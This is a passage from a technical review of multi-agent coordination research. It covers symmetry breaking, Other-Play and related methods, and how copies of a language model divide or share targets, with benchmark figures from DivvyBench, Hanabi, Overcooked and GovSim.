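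The researchers also generated 1,200 random layouts for each combination of robot and location numbers. With two robots and five locations, ASTOP averaged 0.906 and self-play 0.847. With five robots and 11 locations, the averages were 0.934 and 0.654. Two other series in the same table have identical figures under different headings, which is probably a misprint.

ASTOP doesn't need a list of symmetries, but it has to encounter the tied choices in training and detect that their rewards are equal. This is easy in a small game with exact rewards and harder with noise, continuous movement or many robots. ASTOP also needs a safer alternative to the tied choices. If two robots had only two equally good locations to choose from, it would detect the tie but have nowhere else to send them.

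### Training with relabelled partners

Avoiding arbitrary conventions is less useful when the partner already has one. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) instead train an agent to recognise and follow its partner's convention. Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners, which may not have been designed to work with agents they don't know.

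The new agent learns with a fixed pool of partners. In each episode, the algorithm relabels the new agent's observations and translates its actions back. To that agent, this is equivalent to relabelling the partner, so a partner that always pulls lever 1 can stand in for one that always pulls any other lever. The relabelling gives the new agent more conventions to practise with, whereas Other-Play uses it to stop conventions from forming.

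The researchers tested this with ten levers, two rounds and partners that always pulled the same lever. These partners closely resemble the fixed-target agents of 2018, except that here the learner has to match them. The learner trained with five of the ten possible partners and was tested with all ten. An ordinary learner scored 0.6. It matched the partner 10% of the time in the first round, and in the second it adapted only to the five levers it knew. With relabelled partners, the learner scored 1.1, because it again matched 10% of the time in the first round but always matched in the second.

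The gains in Hanabi were smaller. When agents trained with six SAD partners and then played with unfamiliar SAD agents, relabelling raised the average score from 13.09 to 15.40. With six partners trained by independent Q-learning, the score rose from 15.04 to 16.08. For Other-Play partners, which already treat colours much alike, the change from 19.27 to 19.39 was not statistically significant.

Relabelling can also make cooperation worse. Agents trained with relabelled SAD partners learned to give fewer colour hints, since they couldn't predict how a partner would interpret them. When paired with partners trained by off-belief learning, they did worse than agents trained without relabelling. Hammond and colleagues suggest that giving fewer colour hints was a main reason, because off-belief agents rely on explicit colour information for about 65% of the cards they play.

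One can estimate before training whether the method will help by measuring how much relabelling a partner changes its cross-play scores. The average absolute change was much larger for SAD and independent Q-learning than for the other two groups. A team with favourite landmarks should show a large change, because relabelling the landmarks would change which one each agent favours.

### Finding relabellings from scores

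Muglich and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a wider definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry turns one of the best self-play policies into another that is equally good, and it may change some of the task's transitions or rewards. In one example, agents can match on either of two actions and earn the same total, but the two matches lead through different states. Swapping the actions is therefore not a symmetry of the task, but two teams could still settle on different actions and fail when their agents are paired.

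Each designer first trains several self-play teams. A second learning process then searches for relabellings of observations and actions that keep those teams' scores high. Finally, the designer uses the best relabellings in Other-Play. For Hanabi, each designer trained six self-play teams, tried 64 random swaps of two actions and kept the 11 best relabellings:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
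|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

These agents used a different base algorithm from Hu and colleagues' agents, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. The learned relabellings could, for example, swap a colour hint for a number hint, which would discourage conventions that colour permutations leave intact. Forkel and colleagues found that a simpler change also works well in this game. Their agents, trained with a larger entropy bonus and no relabelling, scored almost as high in cross-play as in self-play.

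The results in Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game with hidden information, are less encouraging. The method raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became worse with their own partners. Mixed teams still scored less than a tenth of what teams trained without the method scored in self-play.

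The search also covers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, so it can't connect "repeat" with "switch" in the two-lever game, where no relabelling turns one rule into the other. Muglich and colleagues add that the search's success depends heavily on the self-play policies used to find the relabellings.

### Following a partner's attention

Removing arbitrary choices can leave agents with no way to agree. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, isolate this problem in a game with five cards. Two agents have seven steps to consider the cards before each privately picks one, and they earn a reward of 1 if they pick the same card. Random choices match 20% of the time. Self-play agents matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance level with new partners (cross-play). Other-Play agents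 stayed at chance in both tests. High-entropy agents also stayed at chance in cross-play, at every entropy weight the researchers tried.

Their method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), gives each agent a map of where its partner's network focused at the previous step. An extra training signal rewards an agent for focusing on the object its partner will soon focus on. The signal counts only relevant objects, so the agents can't satisfy it by both focusing on an empty patch of background. MATE also uses Other-Play to stop the agents from settling on a colour or position in advance.

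MATE agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Their attention gradually converged on one card during the episode. Removing the attention map, the training signal or Other-Play reduced cross-play matching to chance. Without Other-Play, the agents still scored perfectly in self-play, which suggests that a visible channel alone doesn't prevent private conventions.

The comparison with ordinary Other-Play isn't quite even, because the Other-Play agents received no information about their partner. No training method could have made them agree on equivalent cards without a convention. MATE works by adding a communication channel, and it requires the partner to have an attention map in a form the agent can use.

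In a second test, which used spatial targets, two agents moved on a 12 × 12 grid with eight apples. They could collect an apple only by loading it together, which makes this a convergence task. MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for ordinary self-play training. Other-Play narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play but lowered the self-play score. Its agents often paid attention to different areas and failed to commit to the same apple in time.

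In a different Overcooked V2 kitchen, where only one cook could see the recipe, MATE had the highest average cross-play score, 132.2. Other-Play scored 116.8 (standard error 10.9) and high-entropy training 125.3 (standard error 14.4), so MATE's lead over high-entropy training is uncertain.

Designers can easily miss a symmetry, as Other-Play's scores in that kitchen show. An earlier study reported a score of only 47 for Other-Play with relabelled ingredients. The score rose to 116.8 when Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on the agent itself, which removed clues about its fixed position in the kitchen. The earlier agents had apparently formed conventions about places, which relabelling the ingredients did not affect.

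### Identical targets still need a difference

An agent can't choose between two identical targets from symmetries alone, even if it has a complete list of them. If swapping the targets leaves its observation unchanged, an equivariant policy must give both the same probability. The agent can then only randomise, unless it finds another difference. In these experiments, that difference was a lower payoff, an unused lever or a partner's attention. Designers who rely on the lower payoff have to accept a smaller reward, while the other two require a task that provides the necessary observations.

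Most of the large improvements come from Hanabi and concern the meaning of hints. The lever and card-choice games are convergence tasks with no movement. The foraging experiment had targets in space, but the agents had to go to the same one. Only the quadrotor experiment required separately trained agents to cover different places, and it avoided ties by choosing locations of lower value. None of these studies published a preference table, so they don't show directly whether the methods remove favourite targets. Researchers are beginning to test language-model agents in similar ways. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a small version of Hanabi with payoffs made symmetric to create a coordination problem.

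In almost every episode of the landmark task, the agents can observe a real difference in the distances, but separately trained teams could still use the distances in incompatible ways. Suppose landmark 1 is 1 unit from agent 1 and 4 units from agent 2, while landmark 2 is 4 units from agent 1 and 5 from agent 2. A rule that minimises the total distance sends agent 1 to landmark 1 and agent 2 to landmark 2. A rule that minimises the longer of the two journeys does the reverse. Neither rule depends on how the landmarks are numbered, and either would work if both agents used it. But if agent 1 follows the first rule and agent 2 the second, both go to landmark 1.

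## Dividing equal targets at run time

Agents can also settle who takes which target during each episode rather than in training, as Nisioti and colleagues' leader and follower did when they agreed on a goal by message. The division may still be arbitrary, but it can differ between episodes and change when a target or partner changes. However, the agents need something at run time that leads them to choose different targets or the same one, such as a random number, a label, a common rule or a view of one another's movements.

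### Drawing a random order

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a team of agents that share one network and are ranked at random. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. When the network combines information about an agent's teammates, it leaves out those with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore looks only at the targets, the second also takes the first into account, and the last takes everyone into account, though they all act at the same moment.

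In the coverage game, this lets a shared network learn a rule such as "the higher number takes A and the lower takes B". The n!/nⁿ limit no longer applies, because the agents now have different information. They fail only if two of them draw the same number. If n agents each draw k random bits, the chance that all their numbers differ is

P = 2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1)…(2ᵏ − n + 1) / 2ⁿᵏ

For three agents with eight bits each, this is 98.8%.

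Trained agents succeeded every time with two agents and two targets, and with three of each. Standard methods with a shared policy stayed at success rates of 50% and 22% in these two settings, and so did the same network without the ranking, even when the researchers added ordinary random noise. But a policy trained with two agents and three targets failed completely when a third agent joined, presumably because it had never learned what the third-ranked agent should do. With five agents and five targets, training failed because random choices rarely cover every target.

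The method did better in the landmark task, where agents trained in teams of four still performed well in teams of two to eight. The study doesn't include a preference table, but the agents share a network and their ranks change at every step, so nothing permanent distinguishes them and no agent could develop a lasting favourite of its own.

The rule that turns ranks into targets is still a convention, though. If one training run teaches "the higher number takes A" and another teaches "the higher number takes B", a pair with one agent from each run would always pick the same target, whichever agent drew the higher number. The agents also need a working broadcast at every step. The paper suggests that the method could tolerate communication delays, but it lists the need to share the numbers within a single step among its limitations.

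### Committing to a target together

In a convergence task, agents can use one another's first moves instead of messages. In the "Imagined We" model, each agent does this by reasoning as if a single mind, "We", controlled the whole team. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that no such mind exists, so each agent imagines its own version, and the team coordinates smoothly when these versions agree.

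Consider three hunters who can catch an animal only together and have several equally good ones to choose from. Each hunter estimates how likely each animal is to be the team's target, moves as its part in catching the likeliest one requires, and updates its estimates from what the others do. The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(target | movements) ∝ P(movements | target) × P(target)

Suppose a hunter moves towards the team's target 70% of the time and towards the only other animal 30% of the time. A hunter who starts with even odds and sees both partners move towards animal 1 now puts the probability that animal 1 is the target at 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If this hunter also moves towards animal 1, the partners gain more evidence for it. A small chance difference grows, much as it does when agents learn the convergence game, but here this happens within one episode and starts again in the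 next. The 2020 paper *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* reports that hunters can reach a joint target from a random start this way.

*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) compared Imagined We hunters with people and with agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning on a shared reward. People and Imagined We hunters kept catching prey regardless of how many animals there were or how fast they moved, but the trained agents did not. In one demonstration with four animals, the three trained agents each chased a different one and caught nothing. In another, an Imagined We hunter started with a different target from its two partners but later joined them.

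Teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, but teams did worse as more of the trained agents were added. In one mixed team, a trained agent kept chasing its own animal while two people pursued another. One of the people eventually gave up on the joint target, and all three then hunted separately. The trained agent persisted much as an agent with a favourite would, but one demonstration isn't enough to tell whether it preferred the same animal in other episodes.

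*Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, an earlier paper on the hunting experiments, reports that people could form such commitments without communicating, even when there were many possible targets. All these hunts were convergence tasks. To divide targets, the agents would have to infer a whole assignment, such as "I take 1 and you take 2", which their early movements may not reveal if they start close together.

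Stacy and colleagues extended the model to cases where only one partner knows the target and can name just its colour or its shape. If she says "red" when one red item is beside her and another is beside her partner, she probably means her partner's, because she could have fetched the nearer one herself. With nine items, this reasoning achieved 71.5% of the best possible result, compared with 19.4% for a model based only on who was better placed to fetch an item and 3.7% for one that interpreted signals without this division of responsibility.

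### When the agents are copies of one language model

A language-model agent receives a text description of the situation, called a prompt, and replies with an action. Developers often build teams from copies of the same model. The copies have the same weights, so little distinguishes them if they also receive the same prompt. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found that such copies choose the same target when they should choose different ones, and that the usual ways of separating them can also make them split up when they should take a target together. They call this pair of problems the symmetry trap.

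Their test environment, DivvyBench, gives two agents eight targets and ten steps. In one scenario the targets are coloured balls on a table, in another they are areas to survey, and in the third they are places in a home to search. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and may also wait. Three settings differ in what it takes to collect a target:

- In the coverage setting, exactly one agent must choose it. If both do, neither gets it. The study calls this setting Competitive, although the agents are on the same team.
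- In the convergence setting, called Cooperative, both agents must choose it in the same step.
- The mixed setting has four targets of each kind, which the prompt labels "light" and "heavy".

An episode counts as a success only if the team takes all eight targets in time. The shortest possible times are four steps for coverage, eight for convergence and six for the mixed setting. A second score, the stuck rate, is the share of steps in which the team takes no target.

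Yuan and colleagues first tried naming one agent the leader and the other the follower. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0, so that the same input should always give the same output. The agents completed no coverage episodes, with or without the labels. An agent could tell from its label which of the two it was, but not which balls to take, so both agents chose the same obvious ball. After colliding, they revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

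A higher temperature sometimes separated the agents, but it also made them less likely to agree on a heavy ball. When two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight. The risk rises as targets disappear, and their chance of clearing the table in four steps without a collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

### Why predicting a copy fails

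Many language-model systems use a method named after theory of mind, the human ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Each agent predicts its partner's next choice and then picks its best response. This works poorly when the agents are copies of each other. If both predict that the other will take the red ball, both may switch to blue and collide there. In the coverage setting, the agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only 34% of the time at the first step and 31% later, so seeing the partner's past choices didn't improve their predictions.

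In the convergence setting, agents' predictions were about 92% accurate, but agents that made predictions succeeded less often than those that did not (86.7% versus 96.7%). When several balls seemed equally obvious, each agent made its own guess about the other, and the guesses did not always match.

Telling agents that their partner is a copy of themselves can make coordination worse. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice can signal to Bob with the light without losing any reward, or give up 5 to show him the animal, which guarantees a final reward of 5. At first, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, showed the animal about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that both players were the same model, this fell to about 5%. Instead, it turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not tell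 from the light which animal it was.

The models often described one meaning of the light as natural in their written reasoning, but different models chose opposite meanings. One reason is that they order the words in different ways. Some put "cat" before "dog" and assume that "on" comes before "off", so turning the light on means a cat. Others treat off and on as 0 and 1 and get the opposite result. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

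More capable models are not reliably better at this. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also wrote a rule for agents to check before acting. The rule is to avoid any action that depends on a convention or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this rule, the agents consistently showed the animal. But any division of equal targets can be reversed, so the rule also discourages agents from dividing them at all.

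Copies may even recognise the problem without being able to solve it. In a group task from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), agents tried to narrow down an answer while their teammates were also adjusting. The agents often noted correctly in their reasoning that the group was oscillating, but they could not work out how to stop.

### Reading a division from the scene

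Theory of Scene replaces the prediction with a fixed series of questions, which Yuan and colleagues add to each agent's prompt. The model needs no further training. At every step, each agent works through the following:

1. It describes the current situation, including which targets remain.
2. It decides whether the agents are all working on the same targets or already have separate parts of the job.
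3. It classifies each target as joint (everyone must take it together), exclusive (only one agent may take it) or sequential (someone must finish another stage first).
4. It puts the targets in an order that the other agents can also work out, such as their order in the list. All the agents take the first joint target. They divide exclusive targets by role and sequential work by stage.
5. It picks one of the actions currently allowed.

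In one mixed episode, both agents chose the red ball first because it was the first heavy ball in the list. Once all the heavy balls were gone, the leader took orange and the follower took purple, the first two light balls. The role labels, which had been useless on their own, now determined which light ball each agent took. With this procedure, teams completed every episode at temperature 0.

The main comparison used a temperature of 0.7 and copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Overcooked scores are relative to agents that simply reason about the scene and act:

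| Test | Simple reasoning | Prediction | Theory of Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivvyBench, coverage | 40.7% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| DivvyBench, convergence | 96.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| DivvyBench, mixed | 56.7% | 54.0% | 99.3% |
| DivvyBench, average | 64.7% | 71.1% | 99.6% |
| GovSim, share of rounds survived | 26.5% | 32.2% | 85.2% |
| GovSim, total harvest | 155 | 207 | 400 |
| Overcooked, dishes delivered | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

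GovSim tests restraint more than the choice of targets. Five agents harvest from a pool of up to 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, or 10 each. Theory of Scene agents usually worked this out, but in some rounds they divided up the whole pool instead of half of it, and the pool collapsed.

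### How much the procedure explains

Yuan and colleagues changed the procedure and its setting in several ways. These are the DivvyBench success rates at temperature 0.7:

| Change | Coverage | Convergence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| No role labels | 12.7% | 100% | 28.0% |
| No step for classifying targets | 83.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% |
| No step for deciding who owns what | 97.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
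| Targets listed in a different order for one agent | 99.3% | 92.0% | 80.7% |
| One agent uses the smaller Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| One agent uses simple reasoning | 100% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

The role labels matter only where the agents have to separate. Other labels can also work, although A0 and A1 gave a coverage success rate of 92.7% at temperature 0, compared with 100% for leader and follower.

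For pairs in which both agents used simple reasoning, listing the targets in a different order for one agent raised coverage success from 40.7% to 92.0% and lowered convergence success from 96.7% to 0.7%, because each agent took the first ball on its own list. Theory of Scene agents coped better because they often sorted the targets by name, which gave them a common order again.

The procedure doesn't depend on identical models, since it also worked with partners from another model family. Teams of copies of three other open models, with 9 to 26 billion parameters, succeeded in at least 98% of episodes on average. Success remained near perfect in teams of up to five agents. However, most of these tests used DivvyBench, and none used the strongest commercial models.

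The prompt supplies much of the division that Yuan and colleagues describe the agents as deriving from the scene. It instructs agents to take the first joint target and to divide exclusive targets by role and order. When the researchers gave prediction agents the instructions for classifying targets, including these rules, the agents' coverage success rose from 72.7% to 91.3%, but their convergence success fell from 86.7% to 68.7%. The rules therefore help more when agents apply them directly than when they use them to predict each other.

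Success on DivvyBench is also easier to achieve than the other methods' poor results suggest. If the leader took all eight light balls while the follower waited, the team would finish in eight steps, within the ten-step limit. Two agents that chose evenly at random among the remaining light balls would finish in time in about 98% of episodes. In the mixed setting, agents that took the first remaining heavy ball until none were left, then chose light balls at random, would succeed in about 95% of episodes. None of the six methods compared was designed to choose at random in this way.

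The stuck rate shows the benefit of Theory of Scene more clearly. In the coverage setting, its agents wasted 15.4% of their steps, while agents choosing at random would waste about 30%.

Yuan and colleagues designed DivvyBench themselves and removed communication from GovSim and Overcooked. The study dates from September 2026, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of the procedure yet.

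### Conventions that form through repeated meetings

Language-model agents can also develop a common choice without a rule in their prompts. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied a naming game, a convergence task in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. Each agent receives a history of earlier choices and payoffs. Over many meetings, the whole group can settle on one name even though no agent plays with everyone at once.

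The payoffs are the same for every name, but models are often biased towards particular names. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they initially preferred A, and their groups settled on it. Ashery and colleagues ran the game 40 times with each of four pairs of names. Every group chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob. Only F and J divided the groups, with 24 of the 40 choosing F, a split that could easily occur by chance if both names were equally likely. Symmetry breaking should lead different runs to different choices, but in the other three pairs the models favoured one name even though the two were interchangeable under the rules.

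A preference that all copies share helps them converge on one target but makes it harder for them to cover different ones. The preference also may not extend to partners that aren't copies. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), one player described a figure so that the other could pick it out of a grid. Pairs of people and pairs of language models each developed conventions for this, but mixed pairs did not.

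### What each method requires

An agent with a favourite needs no messages, no view of its partners and no reasoning about them. Each alternative requires at least one of these, or a rule that the agents already share:

| Method | Communication | Common rule | View of partners' choices | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | A number from each agent at every step | Learned together | Not needed to set the ranks | One shared network |
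| Imagined We | None | A similar way of inferring goals | Needed during the episode | No, people can take part |
| Naming game | None beyond the choices | None at the start | Needed after each meeting | Not needed in principle |
| Theory of Scene | None | Written in the prompt | Not needed | No, but agents need different labels |

Agents using Theory of Scene don't need to see their partners because they can tell from the remaining targets whether the last step worked. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the partners' past actions, success on DivvyBench hardly changed.

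A common rule like this can still produce favourites. If the leader always takes the first light ball in a list that never changes, it will start with the same ball in every episode. The 2018 landmark agents had a similar preference for a place in a list, but this one comes from written instructions, so changing the labels or the list can change it without retraining.

Agents trained with Other-Play may also need a label or a random number at run time to divide targets that are exactly equal.

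None of these studies repeated the 2018 test with partners that always go to the same target. Such a partner would ignore a rank order, and an agent following the ranks would adapt only if its network also responded to the partner's position. An Imagined We hunter should be able to join such a partner, because the partner's target becomes clearer as it moves.

The closest test of Theory of Scene paired one of its agents with an agent that used simple reasoning and wasn't told how to divide targets. The pair completed every coverage episode but took no target on 36.2% of their steps, compared with 15.4% when both agents followed the rule for dividing targets.
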